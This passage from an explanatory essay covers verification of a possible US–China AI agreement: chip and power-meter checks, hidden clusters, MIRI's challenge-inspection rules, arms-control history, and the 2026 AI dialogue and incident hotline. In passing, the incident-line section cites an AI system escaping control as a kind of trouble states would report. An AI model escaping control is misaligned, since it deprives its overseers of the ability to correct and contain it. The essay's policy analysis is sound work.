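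1. The owner declares, in confidence, which programs and data its chips used and what came out.
2. Small devices on the cables between servers copy a random sample of the traffic, and meters record the power.
3. A separate computer, which both sides have examined, repeats randomly chosen pieces of the declared work to see whether the results match.
4. That computer sits in a room that the owner guards, so almost nothing can leave except a short verdict such as "pass".

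Parts of this already exist. The UK AI Security Institute has used *confidential computing*, a chip feature that lets two parties process shared data without revealing it to each other, in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But the paper considers today's chip security too weak to rely on. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had been certified to a high standard. If existing chips turned out to have unfixable flaws, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chips avoid that expense, but precise checks might need one per chip, or millions in total.

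These checks also have a margin of error. If the 5.9% limit that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for power meters applied to Colossus 2, hidden work could equal 87,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine times the detection target chosen earlier. On the largest campuses, power meters would need to be combined with the other checks.

**Undeclared sites** are the biggest gap, because all of the checks above apply to declared machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the search for hidden clusters as a separate task and warns that a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part, because a cheater will choose that part. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden clusters, a careful cheater would build a hidden cluster and face a 30% risk of being caught.

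Tracking every new chip from the factory to its final building would close much of this gap for future chips. It would not cover chips already out, which for China include roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents without a known location. MIRI concedes that it can't fully solve this and falls back on whistleblowers, national intelligence and *challenge inspections*, which are visits at short notice to places a state hasn't declared.

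Under MIRI's rules, a state would have 24 hours to open a suspected site, and foreign officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. That should be quick enough, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s fills 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes in total, and nobody could drive it out past a search unnoticed. The weakness is that an inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention's council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

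National intelligence would still be needed after inspections began, because inspectors would have to know which sites to visit. The satellites, chip balances and informants used in the interim would help find those sites.

### Whether waiting brings inspections closer

The case for a long interim is that it gives engineers time to develop verification and gets the two governments used to dealing with each other. MIRI argues that arms control has usually grown in stages, from openness to limits. The Cold War record partly supports this. By 1987 American and Soviet officials had spent fifteen years arguing over counting rules and suspicious silos, and the INF Treaty repeated the 1972 promises not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. But they already had most of that experience in 1983, when relations were terrible and inspections looked impossible. The arrival of Mikhail Gorbachev,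 who was willing to open Soviet bases to end the arms race, probably mattered more than that experience.

The argument against relying on national intelligence in the interim is that if it works tolerably well, governments lose their reason to negotiate inspections. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where they had trouble detecting them. Public anger about fallout faded, testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A treaty against all tests had to wait until 1996 and still hasn't entered into force. The same could happen with AI if satellite images reassured governments about giant data centers while dangerous work moved to smaller sites or used models that were already trained.

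Delay also makes the eventual inspections harder. MIRI doubts that large secret government AI facilities exist today, but expects that to change as governments realize what is at stake. It also thinks inspectors can rule out the training of new models more easily than the misuse of existing ones. Once existing models can do dangerous research by themselves, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary use as well, which MIRI warns may become impossible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that no set of checks can hold back a given capability forever. Its more modest aim is to oversee the newest models, so that governments understand them and can prepare defenses before others catch up.

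The second argument is stronger for AI than it was for missiles, because each year of waiting makes the search harder. Nobody can skip the interim, so this is a reason to act during it. The most urgent step is an exchange of site lists, because chips are easier to account for while there are fewer of them and most are in large buildings. The engineering could also go much faster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions two grant programs, worth $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025. The paper notes that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation. If an AI accident did the same, governments would have to work with tools that had already been built and tested.

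### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The two governments have begun talking about AI, but not yet about inspections. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration prefers the word "superintelligence" for AI in general. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

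In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had established the AI dialogue with China. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They are also setting up a direct line to warn each other about serious AI incidents. By late November neither government appears to have reported a formal session.

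Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks together and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement includes this. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes an inspection treaty unlikely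 while he is in office.

The incident line is the closest thing so far to a channel for questions, but states use it to report their own trouble, such as an AI system that has escaped control. Public accounts of the line include no obligation for either side to answer a question about a suspicious building. Without a treaty, the governments could widen the line to cover such questions, much as the Standing Consultative Commission handled whatever either side brought to it. None of the other measures in the table above appears in the published accounts of the talks.

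Chips remain the main dispute between the US and China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The rule narrows an export-control gap that had let Chinese companies rent such chips abroad. It may also make China's AI work harder to watch, if companies that rented chips in Malaysia turn to smuggled ones at home. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* also reports that Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
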